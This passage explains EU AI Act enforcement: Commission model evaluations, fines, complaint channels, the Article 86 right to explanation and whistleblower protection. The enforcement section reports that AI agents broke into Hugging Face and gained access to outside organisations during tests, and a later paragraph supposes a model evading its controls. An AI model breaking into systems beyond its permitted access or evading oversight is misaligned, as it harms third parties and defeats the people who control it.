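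If the answers leave doubts, the Commission can evaluate the model. It issues a decision specifying the access it needs, which may include the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the computers that run it. It may ask for all the access that the provider's employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging so that the provider cannot watch the tests.

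The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It must check their ties to this and other providers over at least the previous 12 months, and the provider can object if it doubts their independence.

In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, even before it opens proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and initial evidence of a breach. A provider might challenge this power in court, because Article 101(6) authorises the Commission to adopt only "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards". The Commission could answer that the Act already allows it to request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model.

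After opening proceedings, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings before it can impose a fine. The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages excluding supporting evidence. It can ask for more time, but the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

The provider can see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. It then gets the documents the findings mention, without the confidential parts. Normally only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts named by the provider can see the full documents, and they may not show them to the provider. They have one week to request a version they can share. These limits protect competitors' secrets, but the provider's own engineers may be unable to check some of the evidence against their company.

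The Commission then either closes the case or imposes a fine. It can reopen a closed case, for instance if the provider breaks its commitments or gave misleading information.

Under recital 169 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*), fines should be subject to "appropriate limitation periods". The Commission has five years from the end of a provider's infringement to impose a fine, but each step in its investigation restarts that period. If the infringement ended on 1 March 2027, the Commission would have until 1 March 2032. If it sent an information request on 1 June 2028, the deadline would move to 1 June 2033. Further steps could extend the deadline to 1 March 2037 at the latest, plus any time the case is before the Court of Justice. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and certain events can extend this period too.

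The provider can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice, but an appeal carries some risk because the Court may increase it.

### Fines on public bodies

The European Data Protection Supervisor can fine EU institutions and bodies up to €1.5 million for a prohibited practice and up to €750,000 for other breaches, as DATUREX's *Administrative fines on Union institutions, bodies, offices and agencies* explains. The factors in setting a fine are similar to those for companies but include the body's annual budget and any similar past breaches.

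Fines on EU institutions and bodies are likely to deter less than fines on companies, and the embarrassment of being fined may matter more to them than the amount. Under Article 100(6), the money goes to the EU's general budget, which also funds many of these bodies, and a fine must not affect the body's effective operation.

Under Article 99(8), each member state decides how far its authorities can fine national public bodies. A city council that breaks the Act could therefore face a large fine in one country and none in another.

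### Enforcement so far

The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Later that month, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had used them for the first time that week. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the first use to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

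*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) gives the later date of 1 September, when the Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing. The requests went to more than 30 providers and covered security and copyright. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions.

During tests in the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models gained access to three outside organisations. The Commission took up both incidents, and in September a spokesman warned that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

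Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission requested more information from both companies in October, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Uuk reported in November that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic and was still assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings in December or January.

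Any case would involve a dispute over whether the Act applies, since it exempts research activities and the incidents happened during testing. The Commission could argue that the companies had failed to assess the risks of their models properly. OpenAI might also argue that a fine would be retroactive, because the attack on Hugging Face took place in July, before the Commission could fine model providers. That argument would be weaker if the Commission found that a failure had continued after 2 August, and it would not protect a company that gave misleading answers in the autumn.

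The AI Office's staffing will affect how far it can take such cases. Sending questions to 30 companies takes far fewer specialists than testing even one advanced model. The Omnibus entitles the Office to adequate resources, and the legislature asked in recital 29 for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. But it set no number and left the funding to the EU's normal budget procedure.

The Office can supplement its staff with outside experts and national inspectors, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. When it finds that the operator of an AI system has broken the rules, it can recover the full cost of its work from that operator. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society organisations and several researchers called for more capacity to verify what providers declare about their own models. They also wanted the Commission to move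 from questions to evaluations and, if necessary, fines.

### Differences between member states

Critics of the Act's national enforcement can point first to delays. Member states had to notify the Commission of a single point of contact for market surveillance by 2 August 2025. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), citing the European Parliament's think tank, reports that only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026. This is only a rough measure of readiness, because a country could name a contact point before it had a penalty law or enough inspectors, or the other way round.

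Even when every country is ready, the Act will allow fines to differ widely between them. It sets maximum fines but no minimums, and in some countries courts rather than authorities may impose the fines. Some duties have no EU-wide maximum fine. For example, from December 2027 certain deployers must assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they use it. Article 99(4) does not list this duty, so the penalty for ignoring it will depend on national law.

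Defenders of the system can point to several safeguards. Authorities in every member state must consider the same ten factors, and member states must take the Commission's guidelines into account. Where courts impose the fines, the effect must be equivalent. National authorities also compare their experience in the AI Board, which brings together the member states. At its November 2026 meeting, they discussed market surveillance and prohibited practices. The Omnibus also moved supervision of many of the most widely used AI systems to the AI Office, partly to reduce fragmentation.

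This reply is convincing for the largest AI companies, which will often deal with one supervisor for both their models and their systems. It is weaker for the employers, banks and public bodies that use high-risk AI, because most of them remain under national supervision. The delay of the high-risk rules gives member states until December 2027 to prepare for these cases, but the prohibitions and transparency duties already apply. Under Article 99(11), member states must report their fines to the Commission every year, which will let it compare how strictly they enforce the Act.

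## Complaints, explanations and whistleblower protection

Recitals 170 to 172 cover what individuals can do when someone breaks the Act. Suppose in December 2026 a bank refuses a woman a loan after an AI system gives her a low credit score. She can complain to an authority, ask for an explanation or go to court, but her strongest rights come from other EU laws.

### The right to complain

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act may complain to the relevant market surveillance authority. The applicant does not have to show that she suffered harm, and a consumer group or a rival bank could complain too. For AI that a bank uses in lending, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor.

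Under the current text of Article 85, as given in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, the authority must take a complaint into account in its supervision and handle it under its own procedures. Article 85 does not require the authority to investigate the case, reach a decision or tell the complainant the result. The legislature considered in recital 170 that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" for people harmed by AI, and it added the right to complain to those remedies.

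The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives complainants more rights than the AI Act does. Article 77 requires a data protection authority to inform complainants of the progress and outcome of their case. Under Article 78, they can challenge the authority's binding decision in court. They can also sue if the authority does not handle their complaint or does not update them for three months.

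Parliament wanted to copy this model. In its negotiating position of June 2023, it proposed requiring authorities to report the outcome to complainants, who could sue if they heard nothing for three months. The final Act contains neither right. However, Parliament's version only let people complain about systems that related to them, whereas Article 85 lets anyone complain.

Article 85 leaves other remedies intact, so the applicant may still be able to sue an authority that fails to act, if her country's administrative law allows it. She also has to point to a rule that the bank has broken. She can already complain about a prohibited practice, such as social scoring, but not about a lack of human oversight until December 2027, when that duty starts to apply. If her complaint concerns the use of her personal data, she will do better to go to the data protection authority.

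### The AI Office's channels

PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* compares the AI Office's own three reporting channels.

| Channel | Who may use it | Subject | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints tool (Article 85) | Anyone | AI systems that only the AI Office supervises | No |
| Downstream providers' channel (Article 89) | Companies that build AI systems on another company's general-purpose model | The model provider's duties under Articles 53 to 55 | No |
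| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to the company | General-purpose models, and AI systems that the AI Office supervises | Yes, if they wish |

A complainant must name the country where the incident happened and describe the alleged infringement in detail. According to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, the Office tells complainants if a case is outside its remit and, with their agreement, may pass it to a national authority.

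The tool would normally be the wrong place for the loan applicant to go, because national authorities supervise banks' use of AI. She might not realise this because, as PPC Land points out, the tool's list of exceptions is shorter than the one in the amended Act and leaves out systems that financial institutions provide.

Downstream providers can use a separate channel to complain about the providers of the models they build on. Suppose a start-up builds a legal assistant on another company's model, and that company refuses to supply technical information the start-up needs. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that the start-up can send the Commission a signed form with its reasons and evidence. But the model provider can gain access to the file to defend itself, and the Commission keeps personal data from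 the file for ten years after closing it. A start-up that depends on the provider's model may therefore hesitate to complain.

Some people with an obvious interest in the rules on models cannot use these channels. A novelist who suspects that a company trained its model on pirated books cannot use the complaints tool, which excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, and cannot complain as a downstream provider. The novelist could argue that Article 85 covers every provision of the Act, but that article mentions only market surveillance authorities, and the Commission supervises model providers under separate powers. A copyright claim in a national court is more reliable.

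### Collective actions and compensation

Article 110 adds the AI Act to the laws that consumer organisations can enforce through representative actions under Directive (EU) 2020/1828. If a bank's scoring system broke the Act and harmed thousands of borrowers, an approved organisation could ask a court to stop the practice and, where EU or national law provides for it, to order compensation for the borrowers. The directive protects only consumers, so it will probably not help job applicants or people claiming public benefits.

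The AI Act gives no right to compensation, and any fine goes into public funds. The loan applicant would have to rely on Article 82 of the GDPR if the bank had processed her data unlawfully, or on equality law if the system had discriminated against her. National contract or tort law might also help.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a refused loan. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove that an AI system had caused harm, but withdrew it in 2025. A rejected loan applicant must therefore prove her case under ordinary rules, so she needs to know why the bank refused her.

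### The conditions of Article 86

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, subject to six conditions:

- A deployer took the decision. Here that is the bank, so the applicant must ask the bank and not the company that built the system.
- The decision was based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those that detect fraud.
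- The decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way. The GDPR uses the same test, and its recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.
- She considers that the effect on her health, safety or fundamental rights is adverse. The wording refers to her own view, so a suspicion that the system disadvantages women should be enough.
- No exception or restriction in EU law, or in national law that complies with it, applies to the use of the system.
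- No other EU law already provides the same right.

If she meets these conditions, the bank must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It might explain that it rejects all applicants below a certain score and that two missed payments lowered hers. Article 86 sets no deadline for the explanation and does not entitle her to a new decision.

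Parliament's 2023 version would also have required the bank to explain the main parameters of the decision and the related input data. The penalty for ignoring a request depends on national law, since Article 99(4) does not list Article 86.

Under recital 171, the right to an explanation covers decisions based "mainly" on the output of a high-risk system. Article 86 does not contain that word. Suppose a loan officer gives equal weight to the AI score, the applicant's income and a personal interview. The applicant seems to qualify under the article because the decision is partly based on the score, but she might not qualify under the recital.

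The article's phrase "on the basis of" should prevail over the recital's "mainly". The phrase is open to more than one reading, so a court could use the recital to interpret it, but "mainly" would add a condition that the legislature left out of the binding text. It would also let a bank avoid explanations by giving its staff a modest part in each decision. The recital is more useful on the quality of the explanation, which should give people a basis for exercising their rights. A standard letter stating that "an algorithm assisted us" would not do that.

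### Stronger rights in other EU laws

Under Article 86(3), the right to an explanation applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. Recital 10 confirms that people keep their data protection rights, including those on automated decisions. Two other laws matter for the loan applicant.

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions taken solely by automated means. In 2023, the Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision, even if a bank employee takes the final decision. The test, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, is whether the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

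In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court ruled in February 2025 that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into the result.

A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. It could be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the outcome. The loan applicant, for example, might learn that she would have passed with one fewer missed payment.

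Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its scoring method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests. National law cannot automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is involved.

The second law is the new Consumer Credit Directive, (EU) 2023/2225, whose rules member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks. The consumer can also give their view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. These rights apply even if a human is involved in the decision.

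| Law | When it applies | What the applicant can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Solely automated decisions, including scores on which a lender draws strongly | An explanation of how her data led to the result |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Automated processing in the credit assessment | An explanation, a chance to respond and a review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of a high-risk system | An explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |

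The directive covers the applicant's €15,000 loan, so Article 86 adds little for her. Article 86 would matter more for a mortgage, which the directive excludes, especially if a bank employee used their own judgment to make the decision. Outside lending, it could help a job applicant whom a recruiter rejects after considering an AI ranking along with other factors.

### Whether the right already applies

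The Court of Justice has had opportunities to interpret Article 86. In November 2024 the Sofia District Court referred 17 questions to it in a dispute between the mobile operator Yettel Bulgaria and a customer. The Sofia court asked whether the customer could learn which algorithm had calculated the invoices and whether a court could demand the source code (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA*, 2025).

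Covington's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) expected a judgment by mid-2026, but the Court of Justice does not appear to have published one. The Sofia court made a second request involving the same parties in July 2025. The Court of Justice dismissed it that December as manifestly inadmissible because the Sofia court had not explained well enough why it needed an answer (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026)). Article 86 would probably not have helped the customer anyway, since Annex III does not list calculating phone bills.

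It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 today. The Digital Omnibus did not postpone it, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027.

The applicant could argue that the right to an explanation already exists, because Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and credit scoring is on that list. The legislature could have expressly postponed the article but did not. A bank also does not need a technical standard to explain its own decision.

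The bank could reply that a system is "high-risk" only if Article 6 classifies it that way, and that the relevant part of Article 6 does not apply yet. It could also cite Article 111(2), which exempts older systems unless their design changes significantly. Every Annex III system now in use counts as older. Article 111 makes exceptions for the prohibitions in Article 5 and for systems intended for public authorities, but neither exception covers a private bank's credit scoring.

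The bank has the better argument on the wording, although accepting it would leave Article 86 with almost no effect for sixteen months. That reading would also let a bank that kept an old system unchanged refuse explanations under Article 86 after December 2027. The European Commission supports part of the argument in its answers to common questions, which say that older high-risk systems, apart from some in the public sector, come under the Act only if they are significantly modified. But the Commission wrote that answer before the amendment and about the Act in general, so the question remains open.

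A third Bulgarian case, *DZI* (C-245/25), may help. The Sofia court asked whether it can seek an interpretation of rules that do not yet apply, and whether the Act covers legal relationships that began earlier but still have effects. The case concerns software that simulates road accidents for an expert's report (MLex, *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026)), and EU Law Radar still listed it as pending in August 2026. Until the Court rules, the loan applicant should base her request on the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive, and add Article 86 as a further ground.

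### Reporting a breach from inside a company

An outsider can rarely tell whether a company has tested its model properly, but an employee may know. Suppose an engineer in Dublin works for the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk. In March 2027 he discovers that the company never tested whether the model could help carry out cyberattacks, although it told the Commission that it had.

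Article 87 applies Directive (EU) 2019/1937, the Whistleblower Directive, to reports of breaches of the AI Act. The reason, given in Recital 172, is that people who report such breaches should have protection under EU law. In their guide for potential AI whistleblowers, Koivula and Koch explain how the directive works.

The engineer must first belong to a protected group. The directive covers anyone who learned of a breach through work, including employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and former staff. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation, and people who help with the report.

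A whistleblower needs only reasonable grounds to believe that his information is true and that it concerns a breach the directive covers. He keeps his protection even if the company later produces genuine test results that he could not have known about.

He can then report inside the company, go directly to an authority, or do both. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel. If he reports through it on 1 March 2027, the company must acknowledge his report by 8 March and give him feedback within three months of the acknowledgement, so by 8 June at the latest. An authority also has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases.

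Going to the press is riskier. The directive protects him if he has already reported to an authority and it has not taken appropriate action in time. He can also go public at once if he reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger, or that an authority would expose him to retaliation or is colluding with the company. Member states have implemented these rules differently, so he should get legal advice first.

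Suppose the company dismisses him in July. He must show that he made a report and then suffered a disadvantage. The court will then presume that the dismissal was retaliation unless the company proves that it had other, justified grounds. If he wins, he may get back his job and lost pay. A confidentiality clause in his contract does not remove this protection. He may also reveal trade secrets if that is necessary to expose the breach and he meets the directive's other conditions.

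### The whistleblower tool and the start of protection

The engineer can also report directly to the AI Office. In November 2025 the Commission launched a secure channel for employees, contractors, shareholders and managers, as Pingen (2026) reports in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. He can write in any official EU language and attach documents. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, a secure inbox lets him follow the case and answer questions without giving his name.

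Under Article 6(4) of the directive, people who report to an EU body qualify for protection on the same terms as those who report to a national authority. Koivula and Koch, writing before the launch, had expected reports to national authorities to offer the strongest protection. Article 6(3) also protects anonymous whistleblowers who are later identified.

Protection specifically for people who report breaches of the AI Act began on 2 August 2026, about eight months after the EU's whistleblower tool opened. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* criticised this gap, which left early users open to retaliation. The Commission acknowledged the problem and pointed to the tool's encryption. Some early users may have been protected anyway, because the Whistleblower Directive already covered reports of breaches of product safety, consumer and data protection law.

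Postponing the high-risk rules leaves a similar gap. An employee who reports in early 2027 that a recruitment system has no human oversight is not yet describing a breach of the AI Act. The directive covers future breaches only if they are very likely to occur. The employee would be safer reporting a breach of data protection or equality law, if there is one, though the directive does not cover every equality rule.

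National law can also cause difficulties. Every member state had adopted a whistleblower law by July 2025, but in 2024 the Commission found that several states had not properly implemented the directive's scope or its protection against retaliation. If a national law has not been updated to cover the AI Act, the engineer can rely on Article 87, which applies directly, but a court would still have to apply that article alongside a national law that was not written for it.

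### Dangers that break no rule and staff outside the EU

The directive protects people who report breaches of law, but it does not cover reports of every danger. An engineer may believe that a model is unsafe even though the company has followed all the rules. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the protection covers reports of risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model.

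Defenders of the present rules can point out that the directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a law without breaking its wording. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from the development, sale and use of those models. If a company ignored signs that such a model was evading its controls during internal work, an employee could report a possible breach of that duty.

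This reply works less well for a model that the company has never placed on the EU market, since the duty might not apply at all. The code of practice for general-purpose models helps somewhat by encouraging companies not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities. But the code is voluntary and does not give a dismissed worker the directive's legal remedies.

Location also limits whistleblower protection, because many of the people who build the most advanced models work outside the EU. Koivula and Koch explain that protection depends on whether EU law governs the working relationship, not on citizenship. An American engineer with an Irish employment contract may qualify, but a French engineer employed in California under American law probably does not.

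Staff in the United States can still send the AI Office an anonymous report, and anonymity may be the main protection the EU can offer them. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, says some may also qualify for protection through the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. AIWI advises them to consult a lawyer before making contact.
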